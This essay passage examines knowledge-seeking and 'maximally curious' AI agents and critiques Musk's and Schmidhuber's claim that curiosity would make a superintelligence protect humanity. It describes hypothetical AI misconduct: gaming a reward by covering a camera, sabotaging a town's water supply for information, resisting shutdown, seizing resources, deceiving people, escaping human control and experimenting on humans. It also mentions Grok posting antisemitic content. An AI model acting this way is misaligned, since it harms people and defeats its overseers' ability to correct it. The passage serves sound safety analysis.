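Hibbard objects that this solution works only for a very specialised aim, and people will build agents for many others. A knowledge-seeker might discover how to cure a disease, but it would have no reason to treat anyone unless it could learn more from it. Orseau presents it as an advantage that such an agent no longer has to choose between exploring and exploiting, because its only purpose is to explore. But for anyone who wants the agent to use what it has learned, it will never stop over-exploring.

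Hibbard proposes scoring the agent on its model of the world instead of its observations. A cleaning robot that is scored on how little dirt appears in its camera image can do well by covering the lens. This doesn't help if the score depends on the amount of dirt in the robot's model of the room, because the model includes both the covered lens and the remaining dirt. Hibbard compares this to being confident that one's dogs are resting happily in the kitchen while they are out of sight.

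This method can serve many purposes, but it requires the designer to know more. The designer writes the score before the robot learns its model, so the description of "dirt" has to match something in a model that does not yet exist. If nothing matches, the method fails. Hibbard demonstrates the method with two simple examples but does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

### Accurate observation and harm to others

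A knowledge-seeking agent's refusal to deceive itself keeps its observations accurate but doesn't limit how it obtains them. Suppose it could learn 2 bits about a town's water supply by watching it for a year, or 5 bits by making it fail. Its score counts only information, so it would make the supply fail. Simulating the failure in the delusion box would not be enough, because that would reveal nothing about the real pipes. An agent satisfied with delusions might leave the pipes alone, provided it did not see the town as a threat to its code.

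*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that knowledge-seekers are as prone as other agents to "unintended instrumental actions", harmful steps that would help with almost any aim. Hibbard's list includes resisting shutdown, taking resources, uncovering secrets, misleading people and controlling them. Several of these would directly help an agent gain knowledge. Shutdown would end its learning, more sensors and computing power would let it learn faster, and other people's secrets are information it does not yet have. According to Ring and Orseau's analysis, such an agent also has a reason to protect its code.

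Such an agent also has no clear point at which it would know enough. Aslanides notes that it can never rule out some hypotheses, such as that emeralds are green now but will turn blue after next Tuesday. The expected gain from further observations may become very small, but the agent's score includes nothing that could outweigh it, such as harm to other people.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) extends the warning to an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity. Such an agent would have a reason to seek power, because more control over its surroundings would let it run more experiments. The paper calls for safe exploration techniques or other constraints to keep the agent's influence beneficial. The agent's designers would have to add these, because curiosity alone would not produce them.

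## The proposal that a maximally curious AI would protect humanity

The knowledge-seeking agents in the previous section would harm people if they learned more that way. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, and Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, expect curiosity to protect people instead. They argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would not want to wipe people out, because it would find them interesting.

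### The case for curiosity

In *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (The Hindu, 2017), Schmidhuber predicts that such AIs will be very interested in life, civilisation and their own origins as long as they do not understand them.

*Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) quotes Musk as saying at xAI's launch that the safest AI is "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than its absence. He thought all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting than people. He preferred curiosity to programming morality into an AI, because programming morality would require developers to decide whose morality to use.

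Musk later added beauty to the list. On a podcast in late 2025, according to Newsio (2025), he called "truth and beauty and curiosity" the three most important things for AI. The website Quotewise attributes to him an undated statement that truth will keep the AI sane, curiosity will lead it to foster humanity, and a sense of beauty will make the future great.

Elon Musk set out the argument most fully in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He assumes that people cannot keep control of machines with a million times the intelligence of all living things, so the machines' own values have to protect humanity. He argues that an AI that wants to understand the universe will want to know what becomes of humanity. Wiping people out would free resources for only a tiny number of extra robots, and the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity develops.

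Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that already collected the rest would gain almost nothing by taking Earth's share too. By this argument, the AI would have reason to preserve humanity even if it found people only slightly interesting.

### Interest as progress in compression

Schmidhuber's work on artificial curiosity gives "interesting" a precise meaning. An agent that finds a pattern in its data can store the same data in fewer bits. Its reward is the improvement:

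interest = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning.

Suppose an agent records 1,000 digits that alternate between 0 and 1. Before it finds the pattern, it needs 1,000 bits to store them. Afterwards it can store them as a short rule of perhaps 50 bits, so it gets a reward of 950 for the bits it saved. More digits of the same kind bring no reward, because the agent can already compress them. A record of 1,000 coin flips also brings no reward, because it takes about 1,000 bits to store however long the agent studies it. This agent would therefore stop watching the noisy television from the section on Atari games.

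In *Taking the AI's Perspective*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, report that Schmidhuber wanted to give superintelligent AIs the single goal of finding simple explanations for everything they observe. A scientific theory earns a large reward under this goal because it replaces many observations with a few equations. Art can earn a large reward too. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a symmetrical face, which one can describe by giving the left half and adding that the right half is its mirror image. Schmidhuber expected such AIs to see people as natural allies because people produce both science and art.

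### Whether a curious AI would want people to exist

Musk compares people with rocks, but an AI that tries to make the world as interesting as possible would compare them with everything else it could make from the same materials. Patel asked why it would not prefer a more interesting use of humanity's atoms. Musk replied that extra robots would add little interest because they would all be identical. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, points out that the AI could make its robots different.

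Yudkowsky and Soares describe a device the AI could build that would score higher than people on Schmidhuber's own measure. The device turns a short hidden number, the seed, into a long stream of digits that looks random, and later reveals the seed. If the seed has 100 bits and the stream a million, the AI at first needs a million bits to store the stream, because it cannot guess the seed from about 10³⁰ possibilities. Once it sees the seed, it can store the stream as 100 bits and a short program, which counts as nearly a million bits of progress. It can then do this again with a new seed. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that such devices could satisfy the AI thousands or millions of times more per second than conversations with living people. Yudkowsky put this objection to Schmidhuber at a conference in 2009.

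Rewarding information gain about the seed would reduce the payment to 100 bits per device, but the AI could still build more devices.

The devices also weaken Musk's argument about resources. Earth may be a tiny share of what the AI controls, but the AI would still earn more reward from an Earth covered in devices than from one covered in people. It would lose the information that only people can provide, but every bit counts equally toward compression progress. Musk's argument works only if the AI values a bit of knowledge about people much more than a bit from a device.

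The AI could also lose interest in people as it learns about them. If each year of study halved what it had left to learn, it would learn half of the total in the first year and 0.1% in the tenth. A living civilisation would keep producing new events, but the AI would make compression progress on them only if they contained patterns it had not already learned. Schmidhuber himself expects AIs' fascination with humans to fade. In The Hindu, he says that in the long run they will be much more interested in other AIs and will move away into space, where there is a billion times more sunlight.

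He does not think people should fear this. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that superintelligent AIs will be interested mostly in each other, just as frogs are in other frogs. People are smarter than ants but do not try to kill them all, and the world's ants still weigh about as much as its people. This argument relies on indifference and plentiful resources, so it would apply equally to an AI with no curiosity about people.

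Indifference is weak protection, though. Schmidhuber acknowledges that people have exterminated many species by accident. Ants as a group have survived, but builders destroy any nest in their way. An AI would also have to compete with people for Earth's materials and energy until it could get them elsewhere.

A more modest defence of curiosity is that an agent whose goal is to learn quickly has a reason not to destroy complex systems it cannot yet predict, and intelligent life is the best example of one. This gives the AI a reason to be careful at first, but only if it recognises that people are interesting before it does irreversible damage. The same goal also gives it a reason to provoke people to see how they react.

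### Whether its interest would be good for them

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that a curious AI might harm humans, as scientists curious about fruit flies usually harm the flies. It might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then study the rest in simulation. If crude simulations needed fewer resources and taught it enough, it would not need living people. Even if it began by studying happy people, it could move on once it had learned what happiness does. Alexander notes that scientists have built colonies of contented rats but have also tested how long rats struggle before they drown.

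These examples show that learning about something is different from wanting it to do well. An experimenter usually learns more than an observer, because the experimenter can change one condition and hold the others fixed. Curiosity does not reliably protect even the agent, as the deaths in the lava world showed.

Musk himself compares humans living alongside such an AI to chimpanzees living alongside humans. When Patel objected that people trying to understand the universe do not help chimpanzees spread, Musk answered that people have set aside protected areas for chimpanzees, though they could exterminate them all. He returned to the idea in an interview in October 2026. Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) ("Musk's latest interview"), a Chinese summary of that interview, describes a superintelligence that observes people from a distance, as people observe chimpanzees in a reserve, and values human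 civilisation as a sample of evolution.

The comparison with chimpanzees supports the claim that a curious AI would keep humans alive more strongly than the claim that it would treat them well. Chimpanzees have reserves partly because many people care about them for reasons other than curiosity, and scientists' curiosity about chimpanzees led to decades of laboratory experiments. The inhabitants of a reserve have no say in how large it is or how long it lasts. Musk told Patel that an AI "with the right values" would want human civilisation to expand, but this assumes the AI has values beyond curiosity.

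Valuing truth and beauty as well would not make an AI care about people. An AI can hold accurate beliefs and still deceive others. Patel pointed out that good physicists worked for the Nazis, and Musk replied that scientists trapped in such a system need not believe in it. Even if they did not, their accurate physics still helped the regime build weapons. If beauty means simplicity, as it largely does for Schmidhuber, an AI could find it in a crystal as easily as in a thriving town.

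Musk's main argument for truth is that forcing an AI to lie, or to accept contradictory beliefs, could drive it insane. His example is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has to take astronauts to a destination without letting them learn what is there, so it decides to kill them and deliver their bodies. Mowshowitz argues instead that HAL followed its instructions literally rather than doing what the people who gave them wanted. A curious AI could fail in the same way by learning as much as possible about humanity through means that harm people.

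According to Huxiu, Musk suggested in an interview released on December 1, 2026, that an AI could aim to maximise the overall freedom of action of all humans. This goal refers to people directly and resembles the human empowerment described in the section on lava and ice. It addresses welfare much better than curiosity does, but it requires a moral decision about how to weigh one person's freedom against another's. Musk originally favoured curiosity as a way to avoid such decisions.

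### Whether developers can train the right kind of curiosity

Even if some form of curiosity would protect people, developers would still have to train that form rather than one that looks the same during training. Alexander imagines an AI that earns a reward whenever it acts curious. It uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to Neptune's moons, so it passes every test. Several different goals would produce this behaviour, and they would lead to very different results once the AI was powerful enough to pursue them fully.

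| What the AI has learned to seek | What could satisfy it better than people |
|---|---|
| Errors in its own predictions | Static |
| Complexity, measured in bits | Random noise |
| Progress in compression | Devices that reveal hidden seeds |
| Knowledge of every atom in the solar system | An empty solar system |
| Knowledge of everything that already exists | A world without new children to complicate it |

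Alexander gives the examples of noise, the empty solar system and the ban on children. The noise example does not apply to compression progress, which is zero for random data. But he suspects that something boring would satisfy most formal definitions of curiosity extremely well, and Yudkowsky and Soares' devices are an example for Schmidhuber's definition.

Human curiosity does not provide a ready-made definition either. Most people are more interested in other people's lives than in the crystal structure of quartz, and their tastes differ. To give an AI a human sense of what is interesting, developers would have to decide whose tastes count and turn them into a training signal. Musk's question about whose morality to use therefore applies to curiosity too.

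Musk also avoided moral training because he worried about the "Waluigi effect", in which teaching an AI to be good also makes it easy for the AI to become the opposite. The effect is named after Luigi's evil counterpart in Nintendo's games. Alexander replied in 2023 that there was little evidence for it. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against praising Hitler, and in his experience ChatGPT refused to do so. He also argued that if the effect were real, training for curiosity would carry the same risk, and the AI might come to prefer boring moon dust to interesting cities.

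xAI's stated methods concentrate on truth. When Patel asked how the company would make its model Grok keep to its mission, Musk talked about giving it consistent and accurate basic beliefs, testing its designs against physical reality, and building "debuggers" that trace a mistake or an attempted deception to its origin in training. He did not describe a reward for curiosity. Patel objected that an AI could design an engine that obeys the laws of physics and still lie to people about what it had built. Debuggers might catch such a lie, if they worked well enough on a model much more intelligent than its developers.

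xAI has had trouble with much simpler goals. In July 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, Grok attacked Jews and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X, and the company had to delete many of them. The episode says nothing about curiosity, but it does show that xAI could not yet reliably keep its model from behaviour it did not want. By February 2026, according to Mowshowitz, xAI's former safety team had left, and Musk's response was that safety was everyone's job at the company.

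Musk told Patel that Grok might not keep to its mission and that he was talking about probabilities, but he considers trying better than not trying. Alexander's alternative is to train AIs to follow orders first. Musk could then order an obedient AI to be curious and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people, whereas he could not take the goal back if he made the AI curious from the start. Obedient AIs are also useful now, so developers can find faults in ordinary work before the stakes rise. Developers could also ask slightly superhuman obedient AIs to help with safety research, while a purely curious AI might prefer to study insects.

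The disagreement depends largely on whether anyone could still give a superintelligence orders. Musk thinks nobody could. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) cites a report that he told employees that AI will inevitably escape human control and that SpaceX, whose AI division he runs, must therefore build it first. Landymore finds this senseless because it should not matter who builds an AI that nobody can control. It could matter if, after escaping control, the AI kept the values that the first developer had trained into it. But nobody could then correct a mistake in those values, so the training would have to succeed the first time. Mowshowitz quotes a third position from the writer Rob Bensinger, who wants an international ban on developing superintelligence.

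### Tests on present systems

Researchers could test the training claim now by rewarding an agent for curious behaviour in ordinary environments, then putting it in a new one that contains a source of static, a device that reveals hidden seeds, a colony of simulated people and a switch that deletes whatever is hard to predict. Where the agent spends its time would show which of the goals in the table it has come closest to learning. Repeating the training from different random starting points would show whether the same rewards always produce the same goal. For language models, researchers could let the model choose a limited number of experiments and record which ones it runs. Asking it what it finds interesting would be less informative, since models that talk about exploring often do little of it.

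A simulation could test whether an agent's interest in people is good for them. The simulated people would need food and company, and the agent could watch them, help them, starve them or separate them. Its only reward would be compression progress, while a score hidden from the agent recorded how well the people were doing. Researchers would compare that score with the score of a colony the agent could not touch. If the agent's people did worse, that would be a counterexample to the claim that an agent protects what interests it. If they did better, that would be weaker evidence for the claim, because the result might depend on healthy people happening to be more informative in that simulation.

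A similar experiment could test whether the agent keeps the colony once it has learned most of what it can from it. If the colony yielded 50 bits of progress per step at first, with the yield halving every 100 steps, and seed devices on the same land would yield a steady 5 bits per step, an agent that maximises compression progress should clear the colony after about 330 steps. The researchers could then add empty land to see whether plentiful resources save the colony, as Musk's argument implies, or only delay its removal until the empty land is full.

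These experiments can show how agents with a given reward treat something they find interesting, but not how long real people would remain interesting to a superintelligence. Musk and Schmidhuber support that part of the proposal mainly by analogy with chimpanzees, frogs and ants.
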